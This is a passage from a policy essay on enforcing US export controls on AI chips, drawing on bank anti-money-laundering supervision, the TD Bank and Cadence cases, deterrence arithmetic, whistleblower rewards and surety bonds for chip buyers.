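The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, also barred TD's American banks from growing beyond $434 billion in assets until it is satisfied, a step that VoterVoice's *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges* describes as rare. The fines cost TD's Canadian parent roughly five months of its 2023 profit, but the cap limits its growth in its most promising market, which no fine does. BIS could similarly limit how many restricted chips a careless seller may ship abroad until the seller improves its checks. When buyers take every chip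 on offer, such a limit would probably worry executives more than a fine.

The TD case also shows that supervision achieves little when examiners keep reporting the same weakness without penalising the bank for it. The bank's compliance programme looked adequate on paper, but for a decade its regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring.

### A lighter rule for banks

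The US government now thinks bank examiners have been too strict about the wrong things. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal quotes the Treasury secretary's complaint about a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". It would have banks spend more effort on risky customers and less on safe ones, and it tells examiners not to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own.

The biggest change is that if a bank had set up a proper programme but carried it out badly, regulators could take serious action only over a "significant or systemic" failure. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice, and FinCEN (2026) says the rules would require this consultation for the first time. A bank that never set up a proper programme could still face any penalty.

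This may change less in practice than it seems to. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency acted on failures that were "pervasive and systemic, or egregious". TD's failures would easily have met either standard. The proposal also warns banks against "paper programs" that meet the requirements only on their face, and TD's program fits that description.

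The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and the changes were still proposals in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Regulators have kept imposing penalties. In August FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million, its second action against the firm. In July the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York's regulator $50 million for withholding information from its supervisor, not for money laundering.

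Starting with something like the proposed standard would be sensible for chips. A new examiner of chip sellers would have little experience, and if it punished every missing form, sellers would focus on paperwork rather than on vetting customers.

### What BIS has instead

BIS has agents who investigate suspected violations, but no staff who examine sellers on a schedule. Its enforcement unit, which covers every kind of controlled export, has 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal 2026, according to the agency head's July testimony to Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle.

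The administration has asked for $301 million and 669 positions for fiscal 2027, which would raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. It wants $450 million for the whole agency, up from $235 million (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Money may not be the only obstacle, since GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024.

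Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That is plausible on recent figures, since BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and the extra money requested for enforcement is $179 million. But a few large settlements make up most of the recent total, and the median year since 2011 brought in only $29 million. An agency that has to fund itself through fines might also favor cases against rich defendants over more important ones.

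For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting, though barring Nvidia would hardly be feasible. Courts can impose criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation, sometimes more, and sentence individuals who wilfully broke the rules to up to 20 years in prison.

Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official under President Biden, notes in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official* that BIS can penalise a company that didn't know it was committing a violation. That power is mostly useful against a seller's own unlicensed exports, because a case over a customer's diversion usually still depends on what the seller knew.

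According to a joint statement on Megaspeed by the Commerce and Justice Departments, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. Kessler's testimony lists three recent settlements with companies, which concerned chip-making equipment, chip-design software, and microelectronics and car software, not sales of AI chips.

Meanwhile, BIS is doing less to help companies comply. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, and Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also finds the agency engaging less with industry. Bank examiners tell banks what they are doing wrong, but a chip seller may not find out until it is indicted.

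### Cadence

The design-software case shows that BIS can need a lot of evidence, and that the evidence can arrive late. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, makes tools for designing chips. One of its customers was China's National University of Defense Technology, which went on the Entity List in February 2015 because its supercomputers were thought to support nuclear-weapons work. Cadence kept selling to the university under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center.

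Cadence's staff knew who the customer was. The company's export control officer emailed colleagues about the listing on the day it happened, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later, its head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed equipment on the university's campus, and some hid the connection from compliance staff. Those involved in the sales earned commission.

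Cadence's illegal exports between 2015 and 2020 were worth $45.3 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). When Cadence finally froze sales to the alias, it agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a company closely linked to the university, and this led to two more violations. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay BIS and the Justice Department a net total of more than $140 million, about three times the value of the exports.

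That is a serious penalty, but it came ten years after the first violation. Investigators also had emails and a sales presentation proving Cadence's knowledge, and a more discreet company would not have left such evidence. An examiner with a sample of customer files could have asked in 2016 why Cadence was installing equipment on the campus of a listed university for a customer with a different name, and the answer would have exposed a weak programme even without the emails.

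### Should chip companies copy the banks?

*It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, published on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog in the week of the Cadence settlement, argues that chip companies should learn from banks. Large banks often employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect huge fines if they fail. Schneier argues that chip companies have put profit first because they face no comparable threat. He wants BIS to raise penalties sharply and the government to name offenders publicly. He also wants companies to include compliance officers among their top executives and to audit their subsidiaries, their customers and their customers' customers.

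The staffing comparison is striking, since one large bank can have several times as many people working on compliance as BIS has on enforcement. Some of Schneier's other evidence is weaker. He cites $6.4 billion in penalties that the SEC, the stock-market regulator, imposed in 2022, but these were for breaches of securities law, and more than $1 billion was for failing to keep staff's text messages. His other example is TD, a bank that underfunded its compliance department even though it faced the threat of huge fines for a decade.

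Schneier shows that banks spend heavily on compliance, but the evidence on whether this spending keeps criminals' money out is much less encouraging.

### How much dirty money the banks stop

The best-known figures come from a 2011 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which combined earlier studies to estimate that crime brought in $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2009 and that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion of it. Authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the laundered money, probably around 0.2 percent. In 2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, compared official seizure records with an estimate of criminal profits in Europe and found that authorities froze 2.2 percent of the profits between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1 percent.

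In a 2020 article, the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol called anti-money-laundering possibly "the world's least effective policy experiment". He estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

None of these percentages is precise, because nobody can count criminal income directly. But even if the UN's figure for laundered money were five times too high, authorities would still have caught only about 1 percent. The cost figures are less reliable because they depend heavily on surveys such as one by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells software to reduce compliance costs. That survey put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. In 2020 GAO looked at the accounts of 11 American banks and found much smaller burdens. Compliance accounted for about 2 percent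 of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at the three largest.

Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure, because banks' checks may stop crimes or make them less profitable, just as a burglar alarm can scare off burglars without leading to an arrest. This is reasonable in principle but hard to test. In 2018 the criminologists Michael Levi and Peter Reuter and the sociologist Terence Halliday reviewed official evaluations of the system and concluded that the data needed to judge it mostly didn't exist.

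One of the better tests comes from Colombia, which tightened its anti-money-laundering rules for banks in 2008. Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams found that bank deposits then fell in the towns with the most drug trafficking. Criminals evidently responded to the rules by moving their money, but the study doesn't show that they sold fewer drugs. The researchers also found that banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending elsewhere, which hurt other people.

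Low laundering fees also suggest that bank checks are not much of a barrier. American investigators have reported fees of around 7 to 10 percent in the past, and only 1 or 2 percent from the Chinese networks that now serve many drug cartels. Those networks can charge so little because they also earn money from Chinese citizens who want dollars, but they could probably charge much more if the checks were hard to get round.

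By the same measure, chip controls look stronger. In the Taiwanese case, a B300 server could fetch nearly double its American price in China, so the controls cost Chinese buyers far more than bank checks cost a drug cartel. Chips are bulky, few firms make them, and a smuggler can't turn one into an untraceable balance in another account. The poor results for money laundering therefore don't reliably predict what the same checks would achieve for chips. They are more useful as evidence of what happens if a government counts files and reports but never measures the crime itself.

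Compliance costs also look manageable. Nvidia's operating expenses in fiscal 2025 were about $16.4 billion. If it spent 1 percent of that on compliance, a slightly larger share than the largest banks in GAO's sample spent, the total would be about $164 million a year, well above the budget of BIS's whole enforcement unit.

### Customers that nobody wants

Heavy liability also makes banks avoid whole classes of customer, a practice called de-risking. A money-transfer company serving Somali migrants may be honest, but it takes a lot of checking, earns a bank little, and could expose it to an enormous fine. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of such companies. It had handled most of the money that Somali Americans sent home through them.

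In a survey GAO reported in 2018, an estimated 80 percent of banks along the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because those customers attracted extra scrutiny from regulators. Internationally, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to a 2020 study by Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit money, which was partly the purpose of the rules, but low profits and slow growth also drove them out.

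De-risking can defeat its own purpose because people who lose their accounts may turn to cash or unlicensed dealers that report nothing. Partly for this reason, FinCEN asks banks in its proposal to judge customers case by case. The minerals rule had a similar effect when buyers abandoned legitimate Congolese mines.

Chip sellers would probably drop fewer customers, because they earn more from each one. Suppose a full investigation costs $20,000. That is trivial on a $50 million order, but it could use up most of a reseller's profit on a $300,000 order from a university in Jakarta. A programme rule for chips would therefore need a light procedure for small orders, and examiners would have to accept that a seller who followed it might occasionally supply a smuggler.

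### What it takes to deter a seller

Suppose a seller can earn $10 million on a $100 million order that it suspects is going to China, and has a 5 percent chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, it will refuse the order only when the expected penalty is larger than the profit:

0.05 × penalty > $10 million

so the penalty has to be above $200 million. Twice the value of the order is also $200 million. Even if BIS imposed the maximum civil penalty every time, this seller would only break even on average.

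| Chance of being caught | Penalty that cancels a $10 million profit | Can BIS impose more than that? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | No |
| 5% | $200 million | No, this is the maximum |
| 20% | $50 million | Yes |
| 50% | $20 million | Yes |

The maximum fine deters a seller only if the chance of being caught is more than half the seller's profit margin. A server maker typically has a margin of 10 percent, so the chance would have to be above 5 percent. Nvidia keeps about 70 percent of its revenue after the cost of making its chips, so the chance would have to be above 35 percent. In practice, Nvidia's gain from an illegal sale is much smaller, because it could usually sell the same chips to someone else.

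Real sellers also fear prison, bad publicity and the loss of Nvidia's business. Examination still matters a great deal, because diverted chips are hard to find, whereas an examiner who reads 50 customer files can easily see that nobody called the landlords. If the next examination has a 50 percent chance of revealing the missing checks, a fine of a little over $20 million is enough to make skipping them unprofitable. Frequent examinations with moderate fines can therefore deter sellers as effectively as rare fines ten times as large, and are less likely to frighten them into reporting or refusing everyone.

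Congress is working more on the size of the penalty. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved two bills, each by 44 votes to 0, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). One would increase civil penalties, and the other would let the government bring export cases up to ten years after the violation. The longer period would help with cases as slow as Cadence's, but neither bill would create examiners.

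A fine on the company may also not affect the person who made the sale. Cadence's staff earned commission for meeting sales quotas, and shareholders paid the penalty years later. A seller could give its sales staff a reason to care where chips go by holding back commission on large foreign orders until an auditor has found the chips in place a year after delivery.

### Paying informants

Rewards for informants can raise the chance that violators are caught without new inspectors. As introduced, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of any penalty over $1 million that results from original information, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that had recommended such a programme. Informants could be foreigners and could stay anonymous, and the law would protect them from employer retaliation. BIS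 would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible.

On the $100 million order in the example, an informant would receive between $20 million and $60 million from the maximum civil penalty. A warehouse manager or junior compliance officer could retire on that, so anyone planning a diversion would have to worry that any colleague who knew of it might report it. If this raised the chance of being caught from 5 to 20 percent, a $50 million fine would deter as much as a $200 million fine did at 5 percent.

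Insiders also have the evidence BIS usually lacks. An email in which a sales manager discusses the real customer shows both that the diversion happened and that the company knew. An award program would also give an employee who suspects a board member, as in the Supermicro case, a way to report outside the company. Tips have already exposed large deals. Besides the tip about the 750 servers, an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

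The model is the whistleblower programme that the SEC has run since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reports that the programme had paid informants more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. Since awards are between 10 and 30 percent of the penalty, Grunewald infers that informants had helped with $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. The SEC would have won some of that money without them. In one case, three informants shared $83 million after the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds. Early research suggests that the programme has reduced accounting fraud and insider trading, but Grunewald notes that there has been little study of its effects.

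Employers worry that staff will report to the government without first using the company's hotline. The SEC reduces this risk by also rewarding people who report internally first, and in fiscal 2021 three-quarters of its informants had done so. Conspirators could also arrange a violation and report it for the award, but together they would lose money because the penalty is always larger.

A bigger problem is that BIS already has more leads than it can follow, and rewards could bring in many more. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and rewarded 47 informants. IAPS replies that insiders' tips would be better than most of BIS's current leads because they come with documents, and that the bill would let BIS use part of the penalties to investigate them. Fines would go into a fund that also pays the awards, so the programme would need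 no new money from Congress. IAPS wants the bill to stop BIS from spending the fund on general enforcement, because that would give the agency a reason to chase fines.

The Senate passed an amended version of the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and it has been pending in the House since 21 May, according to the tracking site Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1. Few chip bills have had so little opposition, but this one will lapse if the House doesn't act by 3 January.

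FinCEN already pays informants for reports on money laundering and sanctions violations. An export case can qualify if it involves either and the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, but a civil penalty from BIS alone isn't enough.

The hardest cases for either programme are small resellers abroad. BIS may be unable to collect a fine from a company in Malaysia with no American assets, or from a shell company with no money. Tipsters get no award if there is no penalty, so the people who know most about the last leg of the chips' route to China would have little reason to talk. Congress could let the fund pay a fixed sum for tips that help officials recover chips or stop a shipment, whether or not anyone pays a fine.

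### Bonds on the chips

A surety bond lets the government collect a penalty even if the buyer can't pay it. The buyer pays a financial company, called a surety, to guarantee a sum to the government in advance. If the buyer breaks its promise, the surety pays the government and then tries to recover the money from the buyer. American customs law already uses such bonds for goods that enter the country temporarily. The importer pays no duty but posts a bond, usually for twice the duty it would otherwise owe, and forfeits it if the goods don't leave on time.

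A chip buyer would promise to show the chips to an auditor on request, or to prove their location remotely, for as long as they are worth smuggling. If it couldn't do either, it would forfeit the bond, and BIS wouldn't have to prove where the chips had gone or what anyone knew.

To deter smuggling, the bond has to be larger than the profit from smuggling divided by the chance that someone notices the chips are gone. A B300 server costs roughly $550,000 in the United States and could fetch about $1 million in China, a gain of about $450,000. If audits were certain to reveal a missing server, a bond slightly above $450,000 would make smuggling it unprofitable. If they revealed only half of the missing servers, the bond would have to be above $900,000, which is more than the price of the server.

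Established companies often pay a surety 1 to 3 percent of the bond each year. At 2 percent, a $450,000 bond would cost $9,000 a year per server, or 1.6 percent of the purchase price. The bond could shrink as the server aged and lost value, and end when the owner scrapped the server in front of an auditor.

The surety would also have its own money at risk, so it would want to know who owned the buyer, who had financed it and whether the data centre existed. It would not lose a sales commission by refusing. The Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s, which had a website and some rented space, would have had to persuade a surety to guarantee tens of millions of dollars on its behalf.

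New but honest cloud companies would have the same difficulty. A surety that doesn't know a customer may demand the full amount as collateral. For 1,000 servers, that would be $450 million in cash, on top of $550 million for the hardware. Only rich buyers could afford that, and a Chinese company with government backing might be one of them. It could treat the bond as part of the price, if it valued the chips at more than smugglers now charge. Bonds would therefore suit medium-sized buyers with a record that a surety can check, and BIS would still have to review the largest orders itself.
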